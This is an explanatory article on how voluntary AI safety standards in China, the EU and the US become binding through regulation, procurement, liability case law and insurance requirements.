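# How voluntary AI safety standards become binding when regulation refers to them

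## What is a voluntary standard, and who writes the ones for AI?

Before a company in China launches a chatbot that could sway public opinion, it files the service with the regulator and submits test results. The tests are based on the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), usually called GB/T 45654-2025. For a model to pass, at least 90 percent of its sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks. The "T" marks the standard as recommended, so it is formally voluntary.

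Technical standards are documents in which engineers, companies and officials set out an agreed way to make, test or manage something. Familiar examples set the size of a sheet of paper or the shape of a plug. Most start out as recommendations, and many stay that way. But a law can name a standard, a regulator can build a filing procedure around it, a government buyer can write it into a contract, and a court can treat it as a measure of reasonable care. Companies then have strong reasons to comply, or no choice, even though the text of the standard is the same. This is now happening to AI safety standards in China, the European Union and the United States, through rather different legal routes.

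### Standards and technical regulations

The usual definitions come from the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a treaty that applies to every member of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Annex 1 defines a technical regulation as a document that lays down the characteristics of products, or the processes and methods of making them, "with which compliance is mandatory". A standard covers similar ground, but compliance is not mandatory. It must be approved by a recognised body and provide "rules, guidelines or characteristics" for common and repeated use. Because guidelines count, a document with no strict requirements can still be a standard.

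A standard differs from a technical regulation in legal effect rather than content. The same document can be a standard in one country and a technical regulation in another, if the law there requires people to follow it.

This vocabulary fits AI imperfectly. Engineers have long used "standard" for both mandatory and voluntary documents, as the treaty's explanatory note acknowledges. China can therefore call a document a "mandatory national standard" when a trade lawyer would call it a technical regulation. The treaty also covers goods but not services. An online chatbot looks more like a service, and the Chinese standard has that word in its full title. The definitions are still useful for AI, but it is less clear whether the treaty's obligations apply to any given AI rule.

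Where they do apply, those obligations give international standards considerable influence. Under Article 2.4, a country that writes a technical regulation must use the relevant international standard as a basis if one exists or is nearly finished, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the country's purpose. Under Article 2.5, if the regulation serves a recognised aim, such as health or national security, and follows the international standard, other members must presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade until someone shows otherwise. These provisions exist because an exporter who faces thirty national rules for one product may have to redesign and retest it thirty times. The WTO's *Technical barriers to trade* presents international standards as a way to make trade easier. Copying the international text is the safe course for a legislature, so the experts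 on an international committee can shape a law years before any parliament debates it.

Voluntary standards often use mandatory language. GB/T 45654, like most international standards, uses "shall" throughout to state requirements and "should" to give advice. The requirements apply only to those who want to claim that they conform to the standard, or who must conform because of something outside it.

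### Results and processes

Some standards set a measurable result. Under GB/T 45654, the clearest AI example, an assessor draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank designed to cover the 31 risks, puts them to the model and counts the acceptable answers. Other standards prescribe how an organisation must run itself. For example, ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes a management system for AI, meaning the policies, objectives and procedures that an organisation's leaders use to steer its AI work, and it contains no test score.

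The two overlap. GB/T 45654 also has many process requirements, such as training for the people who label data and a channel for users' complaints. Its headline number is also less strict than it looks, because the standard sets the minimum size of the question bank and the risks to cover but not the questions, and an easier bank will produce a higher score.

Article 2.8 of the WTO treaty tells members to frame technical regulations in terms of performance rather than design, wherever appropriate. That is manageable for a kettle but much harder for AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists a "lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods" among the obstacles to measuring AI risk, and warns that people can oversimplify or game existing measures. This is probably a large part of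 why so much AI standardisation has gone into process, since a committee can agree that companies should test their models long before it can agree on what score is good enough.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

India has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 without changes, as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). Under the standard, an organisation first determines its role in relation to the AI systems it develops, provides or uses, who has a stake in them, and how much of its business the management system will cover. Top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. The organisation then sets criteria for which risks are acceptable, assesses its risks against those criteria, and chooses measures, called controls, to deal with the risks. Annex A provides 38 reference controls, including a process for reporting concerns,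 records of where data came from, event logs while a system is in use, and a plan for telling users about incidents. The organisation lists the controls it needs in a "statement of applicability" and justifies what it has included and left out. A separate impact assessment covers how a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals and societies. The organisation also carries out internal audits and management reviews at intervals, makes corrections, and keeps records at nearly every step.

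The organisation makes most of the substantive decisions itself. It sets the boundary of the management system and the risk criteria, and it can drop an Annex A control if it judges from its own risk assessment that the control is unnecessary. Its managers accept whatever risk remains. The control on testing is typical in that it requires the organisation to define and document how it verifies and validates an AI system, but specifies no test or threshold. Suppose two companies run similar chatbots, and one tolerates a harmful answer in every hundred while the other tolerates one in a hundred thousand. Both could conform if each set its limit through a documented process and kept to it. The main outside check is the law, since the AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements.

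There is a reasonable case for this openness, since the standard is meant for organisations of any size and type, including those that only use AI, and no single threshold would suit a hospital, a bank and a model developer. The drawback is that when a company says it conforms to ISO/IEC 42001, outsiders learn little about how much risk it has decided to run.

### What the NIST framework contains

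In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, the US Congress instructed NIST to develop its framework, the AI RMF. NIST published version 1.0 in January 2023, for voluntary use in any sector. The framework consists mainly of desired outcomes under four functions. "Govern" covers policies, accountability and culture; "map" covers the purpose and context of a system; "measure" covers testing and tracking its risks; and "manage" covers deciding which risks to act on and acting. One outcome under "map" is that "organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented". A company using that function would write down what the system is for, which laws apply, what benefits and costs it expects and how people will oversee the system. It could then use this information to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead. The framework also describes a trustworthy system as valid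 and reliable, safe, secure, accountable, explainable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias under control.

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework leaves even more to its users' discretion than ISO/IEC 42001 does. NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance" and that its actions are not a checklist. Users may apply some categories and skip others, as their resources allow. An organisation that drops a control under ISO/IEC 42001 must at least record why in a statement of applicability, but the NIST framework has no equivalent. This makes it hard to say what "complying" with the framework would consist of, which becomes a problem once a law attaches consequences to compliance. NIST also had no evidence in 2023 that the framework worked. It left evaluations of effectiveness, including ways to measure improvements in trustworthiness, for later.

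NIST has since added more specific guidance in documents it calls profiles. It released a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for one on critical infrastructure in April 2026, according to the overview page for its *AI Risk Management Framework*.

### Who checks

Conformity assessment means checking whether a product, system or organisation meets stated requirements. The WTO definition includes sampling, testing, inspection, registration and approval. Who does the checking matters most in practice.

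In a self-declaration, the provider examines its own product or organisation and states that it conforms. This is cheap and quick, but nobody independent checks the claim. A customer can also audit a supplier, usually because a contract gives it the right to. In certification, a body independent of both supplier and customer audits the organisation and, if satisfied, issues a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 allows for all three, although the only audits it requires are internal ones, which an organisation can carry out itself or hire someone to do. Davies (2024) explains in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* that a company seeking a certificate must implement all of the standard's clauses on the management system, though it can choose among the controls in Annex A.

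Certifiers are businesses paid by their clients. In accreditation, another body, often one with a government mandate, checks whether a certifier is competent. A sales page for the Slovenian edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the formal title of ISO/IEC 42001, has sponsored entries that list certifiers with their accreditors. BSI Group is listed with UKAS, the British accreditation service, and Bureau Veritas with COFRAC, the French one. Accreditation also helps certificates gain acceptance abroad. Article 6.1.1 of the WTO treaty requires governments to take it into account as a sign of competence when deciding whether to accept foreign test results.

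A certificate's value as evidence depends on what the standard requires. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence that an organisation runs a working management system within the scope it chose. It does not show that any particular model is safe, and the auditor does not have to test one.

### Who writes the standards, and who pays

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are federations of national bodies, one per country. Some of these bodies are private associations and others are part of government. They take part through technical committees. SC 42, the AI subcommittee of the two organisations' joint committee on information technology, prepared ISO/IEC 42001. ISO and IEC guard their copyright because sales of standards, along with members' fees, fund the central organisations. Employers generally cover the time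 and travel of the experts on the committees.

CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, work in the same way. Their members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 countries, including several outside the EU, such as Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. Members' fees and contributions from the European Commission support them. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, writes the standards meant to support the EU's AI Act, including EN 18286 on quality management. CEN and CENELEC also adopt international standards. In March 2026 they approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard without modification. According to the European edition, every member had to give it the status of a national standard by September 2026 and withdraw any national standard that conflicted with it. Companies can still choose whether to follow the standard.

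In China the state is much more directly involved in writing standards. Two government bodies, the Standardization Administration of China and the State Administration for Market Regulation, issue national standards. Technical committee TC260, which belongs to the Standardization Administration, proposed and administers GB/T 45654. The standard's preface lists 41 drafting organisations, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, several universities, the national computer emergency response centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Many of the companies that must show results under the standard therefore helped write it, alongside parts of the state that have an interest in those results. The preface does not identify who paid for the work.

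Unlike all of these, NIST has no members. It is an agency of the US Department of Commerce, Congress funds it, and its staff write its documents after consulting outsiders. More than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed to its *AI Risk Management Framework* over 18 months, according to the framework's resource-centre page. The framework is free to read. But NIST, unlike ISO, also answers to the administration of the day. According to a notice above the online version of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House told the agency in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the framework. NIST is now preparing a revised version.

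## By what routes can a voluntary standard gain legal force?

No company has to respond when NIST revises its framework unless a law, an official, a customer, a court or an insurer has attached a consequence to the text. This section describes the eight common ways to attach one, ordered roughly from the strongest in law to the weakest.

1. The law requires the standard itself. A firm that ignores it breaks the law and can face fines, a recall or a ban on sales. China's mandatory GB standards work this way, as do US federal rules that incorporate a standard by reference.
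2. The law presumes that whoever follows the standard complies. A firm may ignore it, but must then prove by other means that it meets the legal requirements. The EU's harmonised standards have this effect.
3. A regulator uses the standard to judge a filing or a licence. An official who expects to see the standard's test results can delay or refuse an application that lacks them, as with GB/T 45654 in China.
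4. A statute offers a safe harbour. Ignoring the standard is lawful, but the firm gives up a defence that it could have used later. Texas offers one to firms that follow the NIST AI RMF or a similar framework, as Fryc explains in *Incentives or Obligations?*
5. A public buyer writes the standard into its contracts. A firm that ignores it cannot win the work, or is in breach if it has already signed. US federal agencies buy much of their technology on such terms.
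6. A firm must publish what it follows. It may be free to follow very little, but it is liable if the published account is false. California has a disclosure duty of this kind for developers of the most capable models.
7. Courts use the standard as evidence of reasonable care. Nothing happens to a firm that ignores it until someone suffers harm and sues.
8. Insurers ask for it. A firm without it may pay more, get narrower cover or find no cover at all.

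This order reflects legal strength, and practical strength can differ. A start-up that never sells to governments can ignore their contract terms but still change its whole testing programme because the only insurer willing to cover it wants a certificate.

A regulation can require a standard or presume that those who follow it comply. Electropedia's *reference to standards* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, classes these as exclusive and indicative references, respectively. Following the standard is the only way to meet the regulation under an exclusive reference, but only one of the acceptable ways under an indicative reference.

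### Dated and undated references

The form of the reference also determines which edition of a standard applies. If the reference is undated, later revisions apply without any change to the regulation (Electropedia, *undated reference*, 2013), but if it is dated, they do not apply unless someone modifies the regulation (Electropedia, *dated reference*, 2013). The only difference in the text may be a suffix such as the "-2025" in GB/T 45654-2025.

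Suppose that in 2027 a legislature requires anyone who sells a chatbot to schools to test it under Standard X, without specifying an edition. At that time X requires 1,000 test questions. In 2029 the committee that maintains X raises the number to 5,000. A seller that has run only 1,000 questions stops complying with the law when the new edition takes effect, although no legislator voted on the change and most probably did not know that the committee was meeting. If the law had named the 2027 edition, the requirement would have stayed at 1,000 questions until the legislature changed it, even if everyone in the field had come to think that was far too few.

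Choosing between a dated and an undated reference is especially difficult for AI because the technology changes so quickly. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) compare four AI standards and frameworks. They expect ISO/IEC 42001 to change about every five years, whereas AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, changes every quarter. Three of them, including the lead author, work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which maintains AIUC-1. A dated reference to a quarterly standard would be out of date within months, while an undated one would let a private company change legal duties four times a year.

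The NIST framework raises the same problem, because NIST is revising it. If a statute protects firms that follow "the NIST AI RMF" and gives no version number, someone will have to decide whether the protection applies to the new text, which will omit whatever NIST has removed at the White House's request. Some US state courts read such references as covering only the version that existed when the statute was enacted, reasoning that a legislature cannot delegate its power to whoever writes the next edition.

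### When one standard brings in another

Most standards contain a clause headed "normative references". Under ISO/IEC drafting rules, this clause lists documents whose content, in whole or in part, "constitutes requirements" of the standard. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, lists the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 22989, which defines AI terms. A law that required compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 would therefore give legal effect to those definitions too, even if it did not mention ISO/IEC 22989.

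A chain like this can undo the effect of a dated reference. Suppose the law on school chatbots does name the 2027 edition of Standard X, but X refers testers to Standard Y, with no year, for how to choose their questions. When Y's committee adds a new category of risk, sellers have more to test, even though neither the law nor X has changed. To find out what the law requires today, a seller has to follow every undated reference to the current edition, and may have to buy several documents.

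### When an optional standard binds in practice

Most of the eight routes leave the firm a choice, so cost largely decides whether a standard binds in practice. Let C_s be the cost of following the standard and C_a the cost of proving compliance another way. Let p be the added chance that the regulator, buyer or court rejects that other proof, and L the loss to the firm if that happens. A firm that cares only about its expected costs follows the standard when

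C_s < C_a + pL

Suppose, with invented figures, that following the standard costs a firm 400,000 and proving compliance another way costs 250,000. The other way also carries an added 15 percent chance of rejection, which would cost the firm 2 million in delayed sales. That is an expected loss of 0.15 × 2 million, or 300,000, which brings the expected cost of the other way to 550,000. The firm therefore follows the standard, which saves it an expected 150,000.

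This is what "de facto binding" means. The standard is optional in law, but for nearly every firm concerned the right-hand side of the inequality is clearly larger than the left. With the other figures held fixed, the result depends on p:

| Added chance of rejection (p) | Expected cost of the other way | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 290,000 | The other way |
| 0.05 | 350,000 | The other way |
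| 0.075 | 400,000 | No difference |
| 0.15 | 550,000 | The standard |
| 0.30 | 850,000 | The standard |

When p is below 7.5 percent, the standard stays optional in practice as well as in law. Officials therefore have considerable power over its status, even if they never change the legal text. A regulator can lower p by publishing clear criteria for other kinds of proof and accepting such proof readily, or raise it by treating every departure from the standard with suspicion. If the law makes a firm hire an outside assessor whenever it departs from the standard, C_a also rises.

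The loss L varies widely between firms. A small firm that would lose only 500,000 from a rejection would skip the standard, because complying another way costs it 325,000 at the original 15 percent risk. For a large firm that would lose 20 million, even a 1 percent added risk makes the standard cheaper. So the same document can be de facto binding for the largest developers and optional for everyone else.

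The model is crude. It assumes that firms can estimate p, which is hard under a new law with no record of decisions, and a cautious firm may follow the standard well below the break-even point. It also leaves out harm to the public unless that harm causes the firm a loss, so widespread compliance is weak evidence that a standard is good.

### Standards as evidence in negligence cases

To win a negligence claim in the United States, an injured person generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the injury. Statutes rarely spell out what reasonable care means for a particular product, so lawyers on both sides look for benchmarks, and voluntary standards are an obvious source.

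Courts have long admitted voluntary standards as evidence. Fryc quotes a South Carolina appeals court that, in a 2000 case about a playground injury, called evidence of industry standards and customs "often highly probative". In 2012, a federal court in Florida held that advisory guidelines are admissible as evidence of the standard of care, though "not conclusive". Either side can therefore cite a voluntary standard, depending on whether the defendant followed it.

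*The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a decision of the federal appeals court in New York, is the classic authority on how far the second argument goes. In March 1928 two tugs, the Hooper and the Montrose, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. A gale came up off New Jersey, and each tug lost a barge. The weather bureau had broadcast a warning the evening before, but neither tug received it because the only radios on board, which belonged to the masters personally, were not working. Four other tows had taken shelter at the Delaware Breakwater, and the court concluded that prudent masters who heard the evening forecast would have done the same.

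The tugs' owner could point out that only one line in the trade supplied radios. Judge Learned Hand answered that common practice is usually reasonable but is never the measure of what is reasonable, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices. "Courts must in the end say what is required," he wrote. A working radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and it protected against a danger the crew had no other way to learn of. The court held the tugs liable.

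The case is limited because it strictly concerned whether the tugs were seaworthy, and because Hand noted that there was no settled custom about radios, so he did not need to overrule one. Later courts have nonetheless applied his reasoning widely in negligence cases. The case-law site Syfert counts 381 citations, including a 2013 decision in which the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit repeated that "even formal industry standards are not dispositive as to negligence liability".

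Following a standard therefore helps an AI company, but Trout and colleagues expect that certification will almost never decide a negligence case on its own. Courts will still turn to the Hand formula, named after the same judge, which weighs the cost of a further precaution against the harm it would probably prevent. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an extra filter costs 50,000 and removes a 1 percent chance of a 20 million injury to users. The expected harm is 200,000, so a company that left the filter out would look careless even with a valid certificate. The calculation resembles the firm's own cost comparison, except that the victim bears the loss. Trout and colleagues think the paperwork from certification may help a defendant more than the certificate does.

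*Operational Agency* (2026) extends the tugboat reasoning to AI and argues that the availability of safety logs and risk assessments creates a duty to act on them. This is plausible where a log shows a specific danger that the developer could have fixed cheaply. It is less convincing for AI risk assessments in general, because NIST reports no consensus on robust ways to measure AI risk, whereas what a radio did was already well understood in 1928.

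Following a standard also does not guarantee protection against punitive damages, which courts award to punish bad conduct. Fryc finds that courts often treat compliance as a sign of good faith, but lists exceptions, including a company that met industry standards but knew of a remaining risk and failed to warn people. Lawyers at Hogan Lovells, writing in Corporate Compliance Insights, warn that plaintiffs may also cite a company's internal AI policies as the standard it should have met. A company that announces it follows a framework but does not follow it may give plaintiffs evidence to use against it.

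### Do courts already hold AI companies to the NIST framework?

Many commentators write as if courts use voluntary standards to decide what reasonable care requires. Fryc states in a summary that judges "already" rely on NIST's framework and others like it for this purpose. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) describes the framework as formally voluntary but now "the operational standard". If these commentators are right, the framework is already close to binding on any company that Americans can sue.

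Fryc cites no case in which a court has used a voluntary AI framework to judge the standard of care. The decisions cited on standards of care do not involve AI, and the one AI case in the notes, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, is cited to show that plaintiffs are suing over chatbots as defective products. Fryc also states the claim more mildly in the body of the article, writing that courts "can" use such frameworks. Web searches found no ruling either, although they could miss a recent or obscure one that a case-law database would show.

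The AI rulings that lawyers discuss are at an early stage. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, the court in *Garcia* let claims of defective design and failure to warn go forward, but left open whether the chatbot was a "product". Such a ruling settles only whether the plaintiff may continue, before anyone weighs evidence of what a careful developer would have done. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) describe how a court applying Florida law found a duty of care from the allegations alone. The defendants allegedly knew of the risks and released the product anyway, creating a foreseeable danger that they could control. The court did not need a voluntary framework to find this duty.

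More careful writers state the claim as a forecast. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that courts would "presumably" regard the NIST framework's practices as reasonable, given NIST's reputation and the wide consultation behind the text. The paper adds that many frontier labs appear not to take one of the actions NIST suggests, which could breach their duty of care. Trout and colleagues also expect US courts to look to the NIST framework rather than ISO/IEC 42001, because in cybersecurity cases courts prefer NIST's framework to the ISO standard, apparently because it is free to read and comes from a government body.

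These forecasts seem reasonable, and a company would be unwise to assume they are wrong. But the framework is limited as a courtroom benchmark because it lets its users decide how much risk is tolerable. A plaintiff can use it to show that a company never tested for a known danger, but it is much less useful for showing that a company tested and then accepted too much risk.

### What insurers ask for

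A company that fears such lawsuits will want insurance, which gives insurers a say in how it behaves. An underwriter has to decide whether to accept the risk and at what price, and certification to a recognised standard makes this easier by replacing some of the questions the underwriter would otherwise ask. Certification can also matter after a loss. Trout and colleagues report that a company with cyber insurance can end up in a dispute over whether the insurer has to pay if the company misrepresented its certification to ISO 27001, the information security standard, or let it lapse.

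A few specialist firms already tie AI insurance to standards. According to Fortune (2025), the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company sells a package of the AIUC-1 standard, audits against it, and insurance priced according to how safe the system proves to be. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, says that certification to AIUC-1, which followed 5,835 technical tests across 14 categories of risk, made its insurance possible. Another specialist, Armilla, describes in *From ISO/IEC 42001 Certification to Insurable AI* how it uses that standard and the NIST framework in underwriting. These are the companies' own accounts of products they sell or have bought, but for a customer who needs this kind of policy, the standard is close to compulsory. Trout and colleagues put the limits on current AI policies at up to $50 million, far below what the largest deployments would need.

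Ordinary insurers are less consistent. Andrews, in *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, quotes an industry figure who has seen insurers consider a company's AI policies, staff training and data controls, but who could not confirm that AI governance is "yet a standardized or decisive underwriting criterion". In September 2026, Rosanes, in *Most carriers are silent on AI*, still described a market split on coverage with no clear standard. *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, a checklist for brokers published by the insurer Chubb in July 2026, suggests asking which controls insurers expect and whether these are "implicit conditions of cover"; until brokers know this, they cannot tell clients which standard to follow.

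Some insurers are excluding AI from their policies altogether. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, a US body that drafts model policy wording, introduced three optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Carrier Management (2026) reported in July that one of the people who wrote the clauses did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Recamara (2026) reported that by October brokers were urging clients to check whether their policies still covered AI risks.

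Exclusions weaken the pressure to follow standards, because an insurer that will not cover AI losses has little reason to care how a client manages AI. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, urges insurers to build on existing frameworks such as NIST's instead of excluding AI losses. For now, insurance makes AI standards close to binding in a small specialist market and has little effect elsewhere.

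Insurers have turned private standards into law before. In 1894, property insurers worried about electrical fires founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which wrote safety standards and tested products against them. In late 1996, UL introduced a standard for arc-fault circuit interrupters, devices that cut the power when damaged wiring sparks. By 1999, Trout and colleagues note, the US National Electrical Code required these devices. Insurers also founded the body that drafts this model code, which has legal force where states and cities adopt it. Trout and colleagues would like standards for AI agents to follow a similar path, but concede that they would have to change far more often than those for wiring.

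## How does Chinese law separate mandatory from recommended standards?

The prefix in a Chinese national standard's number, GB for mandatory or GB/T for recommended, largely determines whether the standard is binding as soon as it takes effect. Unlike the American wiring code, the standard does not need states or cities to adopt it. The distinction comes from the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Standardization Law* (2017), which revised a 1988 law and took effect on 1 January 2018.

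### What the law makes compulsory

Under Article 2, everyone must implement mandatory standards, whereas the state "encourages" the use of recommended ones. Article 10 reserves mandatory national standards for technical requirements that protect health, life and property, national security or the environment, or that meet the basic needs of economic and social management, a category that can be read broadly. Article 25 bans producing, selling, importing or providing any product or service that fails a mandatory standard. Because the ban covers services, it can apply to an online chatbot whether or not software counts as a product. Article 26 instead leaves the technical requirements for exports to the contract.

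Article 37 leaves the penalties for violations to other statutes, such as the Product Quality Law and the consumer protection law, and adds an entry in the violator's credit record. Chen Wei (2022), in *Technical Standards as Norms and Their Relationship to Law*, concludes from this kind of arrangement that a mandatory standard gets its legal force only from the public law behind it, and that this force governs enforcement by the state rather than disputes between private parties. Chen argues that courts and officials should normally defer to a standard, but set it aside if a case offers a better way to establish what was reasonable. This is close to Learned Hand's position in the tugboat case.

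The list in Article 10 is short because the legislature wanted fewer mandatory standards. Ministries and local governments used to issue their own mandatory standards. Tian Shihong, then head of the Standardization Administration, told legislators in *Explanation of the Draft Revision of the Standardization Law* (2017) that these standards covered too much, overlapped and contradicted one another, which made it harder to build a unified national market. The revision merged them into a single national tier, although other laws and State Council decisions can still make exceptions.

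The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Measures for the Administration of Mandatory National Standards* (2020) also require a ministry that proposes a mandatory standard to identify who will enforce it and which law or rule allows them to punish violations. Under Article 19, every technical requirement in the standard must be binding, verifiable and workable. A mandatory standard therefore cannot mix binding rules with advice, as recommended standards often do.

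### The other tiers

| Document | Who issues it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | The State Council, or a body it authorises | Binding |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | The national standardisation authority | Encouraged |
| Industry standard | A central ministry | Recommended, with rare exceptions |
| Local standard | A province, or a city with the province's approval | Recommended |
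| Association standard | A trade association, learned society or industry alliance | Members agree to use it; others may |
| Enterprise standard | One company, or several together | Binding on a company that declares it |
| TC260 practice guide | The committee's secretariat | Not a standard under the law |

Article 21 prohibits lower-tier standards from setting weaker technical requirements than a mandatory national standard. The law encourages associations and companies to set stricter technical requirements than the recommended standards.

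Ministries have limited room to substitute industry standards for regulation. The market regulator's *Measures for the Administration of Industry Standards* (2023) prohibit these standards from containing licensing, certification or approval requirements, and a ministry may not write one where a recommended national standard already exists. The regulator's *Measures for the Administration of National Standards* (2022) have no matching prohibition for recommended national standards (GB/T). They also provide for a softer kind of national document, prefixed GB/Z, that gives guidance on technology that is still developing.

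TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, also publishes technical documents and practice guides under its own numbering. The *Practice Guide for Cybersecurity Standards* (2026), a draft on the safe use of AI, describes the series as "standards-related technical documents" that publicise standards and give practical guidance. The committee's secretariat issues them without the approval that a national standard needs. They can still matter a good deal. TC260-003, for example, set out safety requirements for generative AI more than a year before GB/T 45654-2025 appeared.

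### How a GB/T standard comes to bind

In *Theories Interpretation, Operational Mechanisms, and Institutional Prospects of Standards Cited in Regulations*, Li and Cui (2026) of the China National Institute of Standardization describe how Chinese laws and rules cite standards. Some citations only supply information. For instance, a catalogue of pollution permits takes its definition of an industrial building from GB/T 50083-2014. In other cases, the rule requires compliance with the cited standard and leaves no alternative. Waste incineration plants, for example, must follow HJ 75, an environmental industry standard, when they check their emissions monitors.

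Li and Cui found no Chinese example of an indicative reference, which would leave companies other ways to comply. When a standard is cited in China, a company therefore usually either has no duty under the citation to follow it or must follow it.

Many Chinese statutes also require compliance with "national standards" in some field without listing them. The Electricity Law, for example, requires connections to the grid to meet national or electricity industry standards. Read literally, such a clause covers both recommended and mandatory standards, and companies have to work out for themselves which documents apply. Article 11 of the Cybersecurity Law is narrower. It requires network services to follow the "mandatory requirements of national standards", which on a natural reading excludes recommended (GB/T) standards.

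A mandatory standard can also cite a recommended one. Article 11 of the Standardization Law provides for recommended standards that support mandatory ones, and test methods are an obvious use. Suppose a future GB standard required AI agents to resist hijacking, as measured by a method in a GB/T standard. Developers would have to pass that test, even though the GB/T standard would still be classified as recommended.

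Companies can also bind themselves to a recommended standard by declaring that they follow it. Article 27 requires a company to publish the number and name of each standard it follows, whether mandatory or not, and its products and services must then meet the technical requirements of those standards. If a developer announces that its chatbot follows GB/T 45654-2025 and the chatbot then fails the standard's tests, the developer faces civil liability under Article 36, even though the Standardization Law did not require it to choose that standard. The administrative and criminal penalties in Article 37 do not apply, because they cover only breaches of mandatory standards.

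This system replaced an older one in which companies filed their own product standards with the authorities. Tian said the change would save companies the cost of filing with several departments. An early draft would also have required every company to publish its standards on a single government platform. Local governments, companies and experts objected that this was unnecessary, and the final law only encourages companies to use the platform. The penalty for not publishing is mild. The authorities order the company to publish, and name it on the platform if it still does not. A cautious developer might therefore prefer to say little about which recommended standards it follows, though this would breach Article 27.

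Finally, a contract can make a GB/T standard binding between the parties, even if it never mentions the standard. Under Article 511 of China's Civil Code, if the parties have not made their quality requirements clear and cannot settle them in other ways, mandatory national standards apply first, then recommended national standards. A hospital that bought an AI system under a contract that was vague about quality could rely on this rule if a relevant GB/T standard existed. The market regulator's 2022 rules also encourage public buyers to use recommended standards in procurement.

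Chinese scholars disagree about how freely the state should cite standards in law. Li and Cui advise legislators to choose a mandatory standard whenever compliance is to be the only option. They warn that tying legal liability to a recommended standard can make it compulsory in practice, which raises the question of whether the legislature authorised the duty. Tang and Wu (2026) are more permissive. In *Feasible Connection between National Standards and Novel Laws*, they argue that a standard's definitions and methods can fill gaps where the law has not kept up with technology, provided the statute cites only what it needs. Their example is GB/T 43697-2024, which sets rules for sorting data into classes and grades.

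Tang and Wu's approach seems safe enough for a definition, but it is harder to defend for a pass mark. A pass mark determines who may offer a service, and legislators are normally expected to make that choice themselves or delegate it openly.

### The mandatory standard for AI labels

China has a mandatory standard for labelling AI-generated content, GB 45438-2025. It took effect on 1 September 2025, together with the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated and Synthetic Content, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued with three other agencies. The standard covers how to make a label, while the Measures cover who must apply one, check it and leave it in place.

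GB 45438-2025 is unusually specific for an AI standard. A visible text label must state that AI generated or synthesised the content. On an image, the label goes at an edge or corner, and the height of its characters must be at least 5 percent of the length of the image's shorter side. For an image of 1,080 by 1,920 pixels, the minimum is 54 pixels. A video must show the label in its opening frames for at least two seconds. For audio, a developer can use a spoken notice or a rhythm of short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI".

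The standard also requires a hidden label in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with the content. A field named "AIGC" records whether the content is, may be or is suspected to be AI-generated, along with who produced it and a reference number. Platforms that distribute the file can add their own identifiers, and software can check all of this information quickly.

The Measures build a chain of duties around these labels:

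- Providers of generation services add the visible label where the public could otherwise be misled, and put the hidden one in the files they produce.
- Platforms look for the hidden label when a user uploads something. If they find it, they tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If they find only a user's declaration or other traces of AI, they mark the content as possibly or suspectedly AI-generated.
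- App stores ask developers whether their apps generate content, and check their labelling materials.
- Users declare AI content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide a label.

As an exception, a provider may supply content without a visible label if a user asks for it, as long as the provider has explained the user's labelling duties and keeps records for at least six months.

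Article 11 of the Measures requires providers to meet the relevant mandatory national standards, including GB 45438-2025. Even without that clause, the Standardization Law would forbid a service that fails this standard. The Measures create no new fines, so the authorities handle violations under existing laws and rules, including those on cybersecurity and deepfakes.

The CAC began enforcing labelling duties before the standard took effect. In April 2025 it launched a three-month campaign against AI misuse, and missing labels were among the targets. Since September 2025 it has announced action against apps and accounts over missing labels, with measures such as correction orders and removal from app stores. These announcements show that the regulator is checking for labels, but they don't show how much AI content still circulates without one.

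Article 25 does not, however, stop a chatbot developer from offering its service if it fails the tests in GB/T 45654-2025. Any pressure to pass them comes from the filing procedure.

### Why most AI safety standards stay recommended

Officials have explained the general preference for recommended standards more fully than its application to AI. The preference comes partly from the policy of 2017. Tian told legislators that the revision would prevent an excess of mandatory standards, and current plans still reflect this. The Standardization Administration of China (2026) planned 397 recommended standards across all fields in its seventh batch of projects for 2026, and 10 mandatory standards in the corresponding batch.

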